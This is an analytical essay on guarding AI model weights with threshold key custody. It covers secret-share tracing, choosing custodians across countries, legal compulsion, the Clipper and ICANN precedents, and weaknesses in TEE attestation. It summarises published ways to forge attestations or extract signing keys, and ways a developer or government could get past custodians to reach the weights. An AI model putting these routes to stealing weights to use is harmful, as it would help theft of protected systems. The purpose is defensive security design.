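The tool prevents either key service from decrypting alone. It doesn't use distributed key generation or partial results, because it is designed for a customer who trusts its own computers. The customer's computer creates the key and splits it, and the workload at the other end reassembles it. Google Cloud states that the data's originator and its consumer have access to the plaintext. For model weights the originator would be the developer, so the tool protects the weights from either key service alone but not from the developer. It could be changed to protect them from the developer too if the program that encrypts the weights ran in a TEE and both services checked its measurement. With a two-of-two split, the weights also become unreadable if either service loses its part.

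### Tracing a leaked share

Shamir's scheme does nothing to deter custodians from selling their shares. A custodian who sold a share openly might be recognised, because nobody else should have that number. A careful seller would instead offer a program with the share hidden inside. A buyer who has stolen other shares enters them, and the program outputs the secret. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) calls such a program a reconstruction box. Classical secret sharing provides no way to hold the makers of these boxes accountable.

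Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, proposed sharing schemes in which the owner of the secret can prove to a judge which custodian leaked a share. The small example shows how such tracing can work. Suppose a box contains custodian 1's share and combines it with any share entered. An investigator enters custodian 3's share, 14, and the box outputs 5. The investigator then enters a false value, 15, and the output rises by 8 to 13. The coefficient on custodian 3's share is 8 when it is combined with custodian 1's share, but 15 when it is combined with custodian 2's. The investigator can therefore tell, without opening the box, that it contains custodian 1's share.

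Real boxes are harder to trace, since a seller can make one that sometimes gives wrong answers or refuses suspicious inputs. Verifiable sharing makes refusal easier, because if the custodians have published commitments to their shares, the box can use them to recognise the investigator's 15 as false and give no answer. A scheme that needs both tracing and verifiable sharing has to plant convincing dummy shares among the real ones before any leak occurs.

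*Traceable Contributory Secret Sharing for Secure Multi-Tenant AI Model Serving* applies tracing directly to models, for organisations that jointly run a proprietary model and share its decryption key. OwnYourAI's *TCSS* is a second-hand, promotional summary by a company that sells AI integration services, so its claims need some caution. OwnYourAI reports that the organisations generate the key together without a dealer, using a Pedersen-style method with checks on each contribution. It also reports that if somebody sells a box, an auditor can query it to identify the leakers and produce a proof that anyone can check without trusting the auditor. In its example, tracing a box made by ten leakers that answers correctly 60 percent of the time takes about 62 queries.

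Its other example is a medical model that three hospitals and a cloud company serve together. If a pirate version of the service appeared online, the gateway that handles requests could trace it to the hospital or cloud administrators who helped build it. The public proof would be especially useful here, because the parties are likely to accuse each other. In earlier tracing schemes, only a designated party could trace, so that party could shield a guilty custodian by doing nothing. Dey and colleagues remove the need for a designated tracer in secret sharing. *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2025) addresses the same weakness in threshold decryption.

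Tracing adds a risk of exposure for colluding custodians, but it doesn't stop a leak, and it only works if an investigator gets access to the box. Tracing might catch a rival that set up a public copy of the model, but investigators would have nothing to query if an intelligence service bought a box and used it in private.

Tracing also weakens once the number of colluders reaches the threshold, because M custodians can reconstruct the secret itself, which carries no sign of who combined the shares. Research on threshold decryption covers a related case, in which a coalition large enough to decrypt sells a decoder that unwraps messages on demand. *Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability*, a 2026 talk, aims to identify at least one member of such a coalition. That would help if the buyer wanted a decoder for years of messages. But a buyer who wants to steal a model needs only one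 weight key, which the coalition can unwrap itself and send as 32 bytes. Those bytes would be the same whichever custodians leaked them, or if they leaked from a server's TEE.

### The weight key inside the TEE

Once the last partial result arrives, the TEE has the complete weight key and decrypts the weights, because inference inside a TEE runs on unencrypted weights, as Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) notes. Custodians decide which program may receive the key, but a bug in an approved image or a break in the hardware's isolation would still expose the weights on a single machine, however many custodians approved the release. Avoiding this would mean splitting the model's computation as well. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) explores this approach, with participants who each process only part of a model and never have the full set of weights.

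## Choosing custodians across organisations and countries

If unwrapping a weight key takes three of five custodians, no two of them can do it alone. But if one person, company or government can make three of them act, that party can decrypt the weights whenever it wants, and the threshold protects them no better than a single custodian would.

### What independence is worth

Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of obtaining any one custodian's share or cooperation, through theft, bribery or a court order. If success with one custodian doesn't make success with another more likely, the chance of getting at least three of the five is

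10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.86 percent. The 10 is the number of ways to pick three custodians out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. An attacker would be about twelve times more likely to succeed against a single custodian holding the whole key.

Suppose three of the custodians are in one country, and there is a 10 percent chance that its government can and will compel all three. The key then has at least a 10 percent chance of being compromised, and the other two custodians don't reduce that risk. The table assumes that custodians in the same country are either all compromised or all safe, with a 10 percent chance of compromise for each country.

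| Where the five custodians are | Chance that at least three fall |
|---|---|
| Five different countries | 0.86% |
| Two in one country, the rest in three others | 2.8% |
| Two in one country, two in another, one in a third | 2.8% |
| Three in one country | 10% |

The 10 percent figure is an assumption, and nobody has good data on the real one. The relative differences in safety grow as the figure shrinks. At 1 percent per country, five custodians in five countries would be about a thousand times safer than a group with three in one country. The same arithmetic applies to custodians that share an owner, cloud host or software supplier.

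Adding custodians helps only if the new ones are about as secure as the old. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study of US encryption policy, considered this trade-off for organisations that hold copies of other people's keys. A few large key holders make a "big, fat target", but each can spend more on security, while spreading a fixed budget over many may leave each one easier to break into. For example, if each member of a three-of-five group independently had a 10 percent chance of being compromised, an attacker would have a 0.86 percent chance of compromising enough members to obtain the key. Replacing it with a five-of-nine group whose members each had a 20 percent chance of being compromised would raise that risk to about 2 percent.

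The threshold also determines how often the group can release a key. If each custodian's computers work 99 percent of the time and fail independently, a three-of-five group can release a key about 99.999 percent of the time. A five-of-five group needs every custodian, so it can release one about 95.1 percent of the time (0.99⁵).

| Rule | Custodians needed to unwrap a key | Refusals needed to block it | Chance the key falls, at 10% each | Time per year when no release is possible |
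|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 2 seconds |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 5 minutes |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.046% | 9 hours |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 18 days |

The second and third columns always add up to one more than the number of custodians, so a designer who makes collusion harder also makes obstruction easier. Outages matter less for a model than the last column suggests, because servers need the custodians only when they start. But outages are not independent. If three of the five custodians rent machines in the same cloud region, one fault there can prevent any new server from starting.

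### Rules that name blocs

A designer can write the grouping into the rule. Suppose there are three American and three European custodians. A plain four-of-six rule requires at least one custodian from each side, so the three Americans would have to persuade only one European. If the rule instead required two custodians from each side, they would have to persuade two Europeans.

The custodians can build this from ordinary threshold decryption. Each bloc generates its own private key without a dealer, and any two of its three members can use it. Multiplying the two blocs' public keys gives a joint public key, which wraps the weight key. To unwrap it, a server collects two partial results from each bloc, combines them within the bloc, and multiplies the two combined results. Before the joint key is used, each bloc must prove that it knows its private key, which its members hold in shares. Otherwise,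 the bloc that published last could choose a public key that cancelled out the other bloc's and then decrypt alone.

Six custodians could be split evenly between two blocs, with two from each bloc required to release a key. If each custodian had an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, an attacker would have about a 0.08 percent chance of getting enough of them. If each government instead had an independent 10 percent chance of compelling its entire bloc, both would succeed with a probability of 1 percent. If each custodian were available 99 percent of the time, with independent outages, they would be unable to release a key for about five hours a year.

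The rule lets two members of either bloc veto a request, and how useful the rule is depends on relations between the blocs. Two allied governments might act together to compel their custodians. Rival governments are less likely to do so, but they have more reason to block each other's requests, including routine ones.

### Custodians under one authority

The best-known attempt to split keys between two institutions was the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Every chip had a permanent key that the government could recover so that police with legal authority could listen in. Denning and Smid's *Key Escrowing Today* (1994) describes how it worked. Smid managed the programme, and Denning was an outside reviewer. A workstation generated each chip's key and two components that could be combined to recover it. One component went to the National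 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the other to a division of the Treasury.

To decrypt a wiretapped call, investigators gave the chip's serial number to both agents holding components of its key and certified that they had legal authority. Officers from each agent then brought their encrypted component to a special decryption machine, which combined the two. Officers from both agents also had to attend whenever chips were programmed. NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that one component by itself gave no information about the key, so a corrupt employee at either agent could not have recovered it alone.

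But both agents belonged to the executive branch, so they counted as one party under the single-party test. The National Research Council pointed out that everyone in that branch answers in principle to the President, and worried that corruption at the top could spread downwards, as when the President's office had tried to use the tax authority against political enemies. The Treasury also had police powers and could conduct some wiretaps itself, so it might want the keys it was guarding. Critics added that the Attorney General could change the release procedures at any time.

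The council considered the courts as an alternative, but judges might then have to rule on misconduct in their own branch. It thought the best argument for government key holders was that voters can replace a government that misbehaves. That remedy would not help with model weights, because a new government could not recall a copy that the old one had taken.

The government eventually dropped its key escrow policy. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists explanations from earlier writers, including conflict with Congress and the industry's fear of losing foreign customers, and notes that those writers had done little to establish how much each one mattered. The Clipper programme existed to guarantee government access, so its designers had little reason to put any component beyond the government's reach. Copying its structure for weights would protect a developer from dishonest employees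 but not from the state.

Private companies can be more independent of each other than government departments are, but courts can give orders to all of them. Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, announced an optional recovery service in May 2023. Cryptonewz (2023) reported that the service encrypts a version of the customer's key and divides it into three fragments, any two of which can restore it. Ledger keeps one fragment, the British company Coincover another, and a backup provider the third.

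Customers asked whether a government could collect the fragments. Ledger's co-founder, Éric Larchevêque, conceded that it could by subpoenaing the companies, according to Unchained's *Ledger cofounder says government could access funds on recover service*. Pascal Gauthier, the chief executive, called a subpoena for "the three shards" the only real concern, The Block's *Ledger CEO* reported, though two shards would be enough. He said governments usually issue such subpoenas only in rare cases involving crimes such as terrorism or drugs, according to CryptoSlate's *Ledger CEO says ‘sharded’ recovery seeds could be disclosed on subpoenaes*. After the backlash, Ledger delayed the service until it could publish the code, Blockworks' *Ledger Recover Delayed Until Open Sourcing Is Available* reported.

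Gauthier's answer may reassure ordinary customers, since governments are unlikely to single them out, but a frontier model is an obvious target. The US government had already intervened over two developers' models by the summer of 2026. According to Forkast, Gauthier also told uneasy customers that they could keep their own 24 recovery words instead. A developer can't do the equivalent, because its own copy of the weight key would let it decrypt on demand. Ledger writes the software on its devices, so in principle it could also take a customer's key without asking either partner.

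### Custodians around the world

The domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses, depends on a signing key with custodians from many countries. ICANN, which coordinates the system, runs the key's HSMs through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, which performs the IANA function. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate an HSM. Seven other people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to rebuild it. None of these custodians may be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, which maintains the root of the system.

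IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current holders from 17 countries, with a separate set of seven officers for each of the two sites. No country has more than one officer at either site, and two of the seven recovery holders are from the United States. By nationality alone, no government has close to enough holders for a quorum.

The equipment is less widely distributed. Both sites are in the United States, one in Virginia and one in California, and the policy requires everything needed to activate the HSMs to be stored there. An officer takes home only the key to a safe deposit box, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. The smart card stays in the box at the site. The policy also prescribes the same PIN, 11223344, for every card. Anyone who controlled the building and could open the boxes would therefore have everything needed to activate the HSMs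 without the officers.

ICANN had to consider something like this in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. Kim Davies, the head of IANA, proposed on a mailing list that staff hold the ceremony alone, using the credentials of three absent officers. The officers would send in their keys, or staff would drill open the boxes. Myasoedov (2020) replied on the list that using the credentials without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement.

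ICANN (2020) records the board's reasons for going ahead. Without new signatures, many internet lookups would have started to fail in July. Three of the seven officers for the Virginia site lived in the United States, but only two of them could attend on the planned date, so even a purely American quorum would have required a new date and left no margin for illness. An internal ICANN committee revised the governing rules 17 days before the ceremony. Four holders sent in their keys and staff acted for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) shows that the ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of the usual three. Auditors supervised it and anyone could watch online.

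Nothing suggests that ICANN misused the key, and the holders consented. But ICANN had designed the sites so that staff could hold a ceremony alone after a disaster, and the rules were relaxed as the deadline approached. The officers act more as witnesses than as custodians, which fits IANA's stated aim of improving public confidence. An earlier US government option, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have given several separate operators a share of the signing key itself. Custodians of a weight key would need that kind of control, with each keeping its share on its own equipment in its own country.

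Some of IANA's practices are worth copying. Recovery holders must prove once a year that they still have their shares, so a loss should be discovered before the shares are needed. Holders also leave or die and have to be replaced. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky held a recovery share from 2010 until his death in 2021, and IANA lists his successor from 2022. After his death, the other six holders could still have met the threshold of five, but with only one to spare.

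The drand network comes closer to the daily work that weight custodians would do. It publishes random numbers at regular intervals, and anyone can check them for tampering. A group of organisations called the League of Entropy runs it, and a threshold of them must contribute to each number. Early operators included the internet company Cloudflare, the security company Kudelski and universities in Switzerland and Chile. Cloudflare explained on drand's website that users need only trust that an attacker has not corrupted a threshold of operators, whereas older services required trust in a single operator.

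The drand network shows that organisations on several continents can run a threshold service automatically, without flying anyone to a ceremony. Its membership also changes. League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service*, in a copy from 2024, put the number of organisations at over twenty, while a drand page from July 2026 gives 15. A group of weight custodians that shrank like this would have to reset its threshold, or an 11-of-20 rule would become 11-of-15.

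drand's operators have not faced much pressure, though. The random numbers become public anyway, so a government gains little by compelling the operators, whereas a share of a weight key would be worth a great deal. They also run the same software, and a malicious update that all of them installed could defeat the threshold whatever countries they were in.

### How a court reaches a share

The National Research Council noted that private key holders are subject to the laws of the government under whose jurisdiction they operate. A court order can also reach a share stored in another country. Under US federal rules, a court can order a party to a lawsuit to produce documents and objects in its "possession, custody, or control". Possession covers a share in a company's own safe, but control is broader. Some federal courts ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the item on demand,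 while others ask whether it has the practical ability to get it. By either standard, a Californian company could control a share in a Zurich vault if it is entitled to ask for it back.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 uses the same phrase. It requires communications and cloud companies to hand over customers' data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it abroad. Congress passed the act during a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Whether it would apply to a key share depends on whether the custodian provides that kind of service and whether the share counts as a customer's data.

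Who owns each custodian also matters. Courts commonly treat a parent company as controlling the documents of a subsidiary it wholly owns. Reaching a parent's documents through its subsidiary is harder, but sometimes possible when the two share systems or staff.

| Custodian | Country | Tie to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| British subsidiary of an American audit firm | United Kingdom | The parent company can instruct it |
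| Charitable foundation | Switzerland | Its contract lets the developer recall the share |
| Data-centre company | Japan | It keeps its share on an American cloud service |
| University | Germany | None obvious |
| Bank | Singapore | None obvious |

The US government might be able to obtain three shares without contacting any foreign authority by sending orders to the audit firm's parent, the developer and the cloud company. The Japanese company could cut its tie to the US by keeping its share in its own HSM, and the developer could cut the Swiss custodian's tie by changing the contract.

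A government with no such tie can ask the custodian's own government for help, usually under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The foreign authorities then apply their own law and may refuse. These requests often take months, which would give a custodian time to contest one. But friendly governments can move faster when both want the result, and an intelligence service could bypass the process by stealing a share. A foreign law that forbids disclosure may not prevent it either, because American courts sometimes order a company to comply anyway after weighing the conflict.

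Secret orders can hide how close a government is to obtaining the threshold number of key shares. In 1995 the FBI wanted companies that held keys to keep requests and the requesting agency confidential, according to a list that the National Research Council reproduced. If three weight custodians received confidential orders, each might believe it was the only one. The FBI also wanted companies that held keys for domestic products to operate in the United States and not to be foreign companies or countries.

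A government might order a custodian to hand over its share, much as a US court ordered the email provider Lavabit to surrender its private encryption keys in 2013. Keeping the share in an HSM that cannot export it would prevent the custodian from handing it over, but the government could still order it to use the share or to add a measurement to its approved list. It is uncertain whether a court could compel a custodian to approve a program, as it was when the FBI wanted Apple to sign one.

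Contracts can extend a government's reach as well as limit it. The National Research Council described how a seller of encryption products could require foreign customers, as a condition of sale, to deposit their keys where American police could get them. A government could similarly order a developer to use any contractual power it had over its custodians. To avoid this, the custody agreement should not let the developer demand a share back, dismiss a custodian or choose a replacement alone. The remaining custodians could vote on replacements, and a departing custodian could hand its share to its successor instead of the developer.

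The custodian also needs the right to refuse to approve a build. If its contract required it to approve every build that passed certain tests, a court might enforce that requirement for a build the government had ordered. Investors may dislike these terms, since the company's most valuable asset would then depend on outsiders it could not instruct.

### What custodians would do each week

People can approve builds of the inference software and leave the launches to an automated service at each custodian, since they can't approve every server restart. Suppose the developer submits a new build on Monday. Reviewers at each custodian check that it matches its source code and read what has changed. By Thursday, three custodians have added the build's measurement to their lists of approved builds. From then on, any server that attests to that build receives partial results within seconds, and staff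 look at the launch records only if something seems unusual.

If two reviewers at each of five custodians spent two days on every weekly build, the work would take 20 working days a week, or four full-time staff. A company training frontier models could afford that, but few people can spot a deliberately hidden flaw in inference code. If the custodians therefore shared one audit firm, anyone who deceived or compelled that firm could get a malicious build onto all five lists. With two firms, one would still serve at least three custodians, which is enough to meet the threshold. The custodians would need at least three firms, with none serving more than two of them.

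Automated services can apply their own rules, such as refusing servers outside a list of known data centres or alerting a person if launches suddenly increase. These rules would help custodians notice something wrong, but a malicious build on an approved server needs only one successful launch to copy the weights.

Urgent fixes are the hardest part. If attackers start to exploit a bug, the developer will want a new build approved within hours, and three custodians may approve it after a quick look. A government might present a malicious build as an urgent fix to get it approved. The ICANN board had weeks to decide and still chose to relax its normal rules. One safeguard is for the custodians to keep an older, simpler build on their lists for the developer to use while they review the fix properly, but this fails if the older build has the same bug.

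### Custodians who refuse, fail or turn hostile

Under a three-of-five rule, any three custodians can prevent new servers from loading the model. Servers that already have the weights can keep running it until they restart. The approved software could request new permission every 24 hours and erase the weights if it received none. Any three custodians could then shut the model down everywhere within a day, if the software worked as intended.

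Some people would welcome the custodians' power to refuse a key release as a check on a developer that ignored warnings about a dangerous model. But a government that could compel three custodians to release a key could also compel them to refuse, and any rival, campaigner or criminal who influenced three of them would have the same power. In June 2026, the US government took two of Anthropic's models offline by ordering the company to restrict them. If custodians were abroad, a foreign government might be able to do the same to an American model.

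The developer could limit refusals to stated grounds, such as a failed build check, but that would weaken the custodians' right to resist a compelled build. It could also lower the threshold so that blocking a release takes more refusals, but then fewer custodians would need to collude. Under a five-of-five rule, a single custodian could demand money every time the developer wanted to start a server. A custodian could also send false partial results, but the server could detect them from the attached proofs and use another custodian's answer if the rule didn't require all of them.

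A custodian's insolvency is a less obvious danger. An administrator takes over its assets, experienced staff leave, and someone may sell the computer that holds the share, possibly to another custodian or the developer. According to the National Research Council, the criteria NIST drafted for key holders in 1995 included a certificate of good standing, a credit report, professional liability insurance, and two copies of each key component in independent locations. Credit checks can give early warning, but insurance only pays money after a leak, and a second copy of a share gives thieves another chance to steal it.

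The remaining custodians can replace a failed one by refreshing their shares and giving a new share to a successor, as long as there are enough of them to meet the threshold. In a three-of-five group, two failures leave only the three custodians needed, so the group should replace the first custodian that fails without waiting for a second failure. If two members merge, the group should also replace one of them, because the merged company would hold two of the three shares needed.

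### Joint and international custody

No frontier developer is publicly known to have given outside organisations shares of its weight key. Proposals for international control of AI have mostly concerned institutions rather than keys. In 2023, for example, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, an international body that would be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced systems. Such a body would be a single custodian unless its member states held shares of its models' keys.

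Nuclear policy offers some precedents. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage dangerous atomic activities, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. On a smaller scale, the International Atomic Energy Agency has owned a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019, which countries can buy from if their normal supply fails. Because the fuel is on Kazakh soil, Kazakhstan could physically seize it. A key share is easier to protect from its host, because whoever seized it would learn nothing about the key without enough of the other shares.

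An intergovernmental organisation could be a useful custodian because treaties and host-country agreements generally make its archives immune from search and its staff immune from local courts for their official work. A government that wanted the organisation's key share would have to persuade the organisation or break the agreement. This protection is weaker against powerful member states, which provide money and influence appointments, so one organisation should hold only one share.

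The main obstacle to using foreign custodians might be the developer's own government. In the 1990s the FBI objected to foreign key holders for communications and stored files, and a state that regards a model as a military asset would probably object more strongly. The US government singled out foreign nationals in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. A foreign custodian with one share could not use the model or read its weights, but a government might still refuse to let a foreign organisation help decide when an American company could run it.

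## Who vouches for the hardware

Five custodians in five countries may all rely on the same signature. Each checks an attestation before sending a partial result, and the only reason to believe the attestation is that a genuine AMD, Intel or NVIDIA chip signed it. Anyone who can produce such a signature without a genuine TEE can deceive all five custodians with the same false report, so the threshold doesn't protect against this attack.

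### From the chip to the verdict

The chain of trust starts with a secret that the maker puts into each chip. The chip derives a key from this secret and uses it to sign its reports. The maker certifies the signing key under its own root key, so a verifier who has the root public key can trace any report back to the maker. AMD publishes its chips' certificates through an online service, where verifiers look them up by chip identifier and firmware version.

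The firmware version matters because AMD changes the signing key with each version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret, S_255, and hashes it repeatedly:

S_254 = H(S_255), S_253 = H(S_254), and so on down.

Firmware version 20 receives S_20 and derives its signing key from it. Anyone who breaks version 20 can hash S_20 to get S_19, but can't reverse the hash to get S_21. If AMD fixes the flaw in version 21 and the release policy requires at least that version, keys stolen from version 20 stop working. But anyone who obtains the root secret can calculate the key for every version, including future ones.

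A verifier also has to compare the contents of the signed report with reference values. NVIDIA runs a Remote Attestation Service that checks GPU and CPU evidence against a "reference integrity manifest", a list of known-good values. Customers can also check the GPU evidence themselves with NVIDIA software, but the certificates, revocation data and GPU reference values still come from NVIDIA.

On Azure, Microsoft's attestation service vouches for the hardware before a key is released. Microsoft's rule against other providers dates from May 2024 and may have changed since, so a custodian that depends on it should test it by offering Key Vault a token from another server. Allowing other providers wouldn't necessarily add a safeguard, because the 2024 policy format treats the accepted authorities as alternatives. If a policy named a second attestation service, Key Vault would accept a token from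 either one, when a custodian would want to require both.

Reference values also cover only what the hardware measures. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Inference, which processes users' messages with AI inside TEEs, before its launch and found several vulnerabilities that undermined the system's privacy. Meta has patched them all. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any unmeasured input can become a vulnerability. For weights, such an input might be a configuration file that tells an approved program where to write its output.

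### What each link could do alone

| Link | Who controls it | What that party could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in the chip | The maker, and anyone who extracts it | Sign a report for a machine that has no TEE |
| Certificate | The maker | Certify a signing key that no chip contains |
| Verification service | NVIDIA, Microsoft or another operator | Issue a "pass" for a machine that failed |
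| Reference values | The maker for firmware, the developer or custodians for the workload | Approve firmware or software that leaks the key |

A chip maker could forge an attestation report without inventing a device. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the maker knows either the chip's attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. It could therefore sign a report in the name of a real server in a real data centre. The custodians would see the right measurement, a recent firmware version and a valid certificate, and would encrypt their partial results to whatever public key the report contained.

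The hardware maker would still need the encrypted files and the wrapped weight key, which AMD, Intel and NVIDIA normally don't have. The operator of a verification service may have easier access to them. On Azure, Microsoft can run the attestation service, the key vault and the storage that holds the files, and it manages the accounts that control who may request a key. A developer that uses Azure for everything therefore trusts Microsoft not to misuse its control at any step, even if the developer's release policy is locked and names the exact software.

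AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all have their headquarters in Santa Clara, California, so the US government could order one of them to sign a false report and also order an American developer to supply the files. Whether a court would uphold the first order is uncertain, as it was when the FBI wanted Apple's signature. If a court did, the custodians abroad would send their partial results without receiving an order or knowing that anything was wrong. Custodians in different countries therefore also need to consider where the hardware maker is.

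The chain also depends on signatures that nobody can forge mathematically. AMD's reports use ECDSA P-384, a signature method that a large quantum computer could break. On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. Unlike stored ciphertext, a forged attestation is useful only while a broker still accepts that type of signature. Custodians could stop accepting vulnerable signatures in time, but the developer would then have to replace any chip whose signing method is fixed in hardware.

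### Signing keys outside the chips

TEE makers have always excluded physical attacks from their threat models, as Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) points out. That exclusion is harder to accept because these attacks don't require a specialised laboratory. Since late 2024, academic teams have carried them out with equipment costing between $10 and about $1,000.

| Finding | Reported cost | Products | What the researchers obtained |
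|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Data from protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | An attestation signing key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Cryptographic keys, including Intel attestation keys |
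| Shen and Qin (2026) | No special hardware | First-generation AMD SEV-SNP | The root secret behind a chip's attestation keys |

BadRAM led AMD to issue firmware that checks the memory when a server starts. Battering RAM, a later attack from the same team, can bypass current defences, according to SecurityWeek. In its announcement, KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work with the University of Birmingham, called the weakness fundamental.

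TEE.fail is the most serious of the physical attacks for custody. In it, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix extracted attestation keys from some machines that were fully updated and still rated as trusted, according to The Hacker News (2025). They used extracted keys to run AI workloads without TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. They didn't need NVIDIA's signing key, so the GPU's evidence is of limited use when the CPU's evidence is false.

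The attacks described in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) require physical access to the server and control of its operating system. An intruder may find it hard to get both, but the machine's owner already has them.

Intel and AMD published advisories on TEE.fail, SecurityWeek reported, but neither plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Sakurai explains that a real fix would require changing the processor's memory encryption. An older version of SGX for consumer PCs resisted this class of attack, but Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Sakurai therefore thinks it is unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. He works for a company that sells confidential-computing technology and is proposing an alternative, but Intel's and AMD's responses support his view.

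Shen and Qin's result is worse in one respect, because it required no physical tampering. They used software alone to obtain the root secret of first-generation SEV-SNP processors, which AMD calls Milan. With that secret, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version, so a release policy that requires the latest firmware would accept the forgery. Shen and Qin reported two linked flaws to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD published a security notice on the first. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so custodians can protect against it by refusing that generation, if the developer has newer servers.

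Earlier software attacks also defeated individual protections. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, which extracted model weights from a TEE in 2024, and a flaw that Google found in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws like these, but attackers keep any keys or weights they have already taken.

### When the suspect owns the machine

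A valid signature shows that someone used the chip's key, but it can't show that the key is still only inside the chip. For an ordinary cloud customer, the risk is that a dishonest data-centre employee has extracted the key. In a scheme meant to keep weights from their own developer, the developer may own the server.

Suppose a developer has deleted its readable weights and its copy of the weight key but kept the encrypted files, and any three of five custodians can unwrap the key for an approved Intel server. If the developer extracts the attestation key from one of its own Intel servers, it can forge a report that contains the approved measurement and the public key of an ordinary computer. Three custodians check the report, find nothing wrong and send their partial results. The developer can then read its weights without persuading or corrupting any custodian.

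Such a company could easily afford the equipment, and it probably employs better hardware engineers than most universities. Secrecy would be harder, since several employees would have to know and every custodian would have a record of the launch. A developer compelled by a government would face the same obstacles, but the government could order the developer's staff to keep quiet.

If the developer rents the servers, this power passes to the cloud operator, which also has the encrypted files. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, points out that the security model already assumes the operator will not attack the chips.

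*Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for certifying proprietary software without disclosing it, recommends that no party with an incentive to cheat have physical access to the TEE. It suggests a neutral host, and regards cloud companies as natural candidates because they guard their data centres closely and often don't disclose their locations. Neutral hosts are harder to find for model weights, because Google trains its own frontier models, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all invested in AI developers. Undisclosed locations also prevent the key custodians from sending inspectors.

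People who study private messaging have raised a similar doubt. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Erica Portnoy and Thorin Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, still see a conflict between AI and the privacy of encrypted chats, even when the AI runs in TEEs on a company's servers. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, writing as dkg, had argued in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* (2025) that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. He also recommended local computing.

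Their concern is users' messages, but a frontier developer is a comparable adversary, with money, expertise and its own machines. Their remedy doesn't work for weights, though. A user can keep a message on a phone and avoid the company's server, but the equivalent for weights would be to keep them on the developer's own computers, which the custodians are supposed to prevent.

### Requiring evidence from several makers

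If no single maker is trustworthy enough, a designer can require an attacker to defeat hardware from several. The messaging service Signal has worked on this for Secure Value Recovery, which lets users restore account data on a new phone with a short PIN. As with Apple's and WhatsApp's backups, security depends on a limit on wrong guesses, and an attacker who broke the server's TEE could remove that limit. In 2024 Connell and colleagues described a version called SVR3 that divides the job among Intel SGX on Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP on Google's and Nitro on Amazon's, so an attacker has to defeat all three TEEs to recover a user's secret.

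Using several hardware makers reduces risk only if the release policy requires evidence from all of them. Suppose each of two makers has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious break. A policy that accepts either maker's TEE has a 19 percent chance of failing, because a break in either is enough, while a policy that requires both has a 1 percent chance. Many release policies accept any of several server types for convenience, so adding a maker to them increases the risk.

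The breaks are not independent, though. Battering RAM and TEE.fail each affected both Intel and AMD because the two companies had chosen similar memory encryption. None of the findings in the table concerned Amazon's Nitro system, but Amazon designs that hardware, signs its attestations and runs the data centers. In SVR3, Signal writes the software for all three TEEs, so the same bug could appear in each. Every company involved is also American.

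If custodians keep their shares in TEEs, they should make sure that no single maker's hardware protects enough shares to meet the threshold. In a three-of-five group, two could use Intel, two AMD and one Nitro. A break in any one technology would then expose at most two shares.

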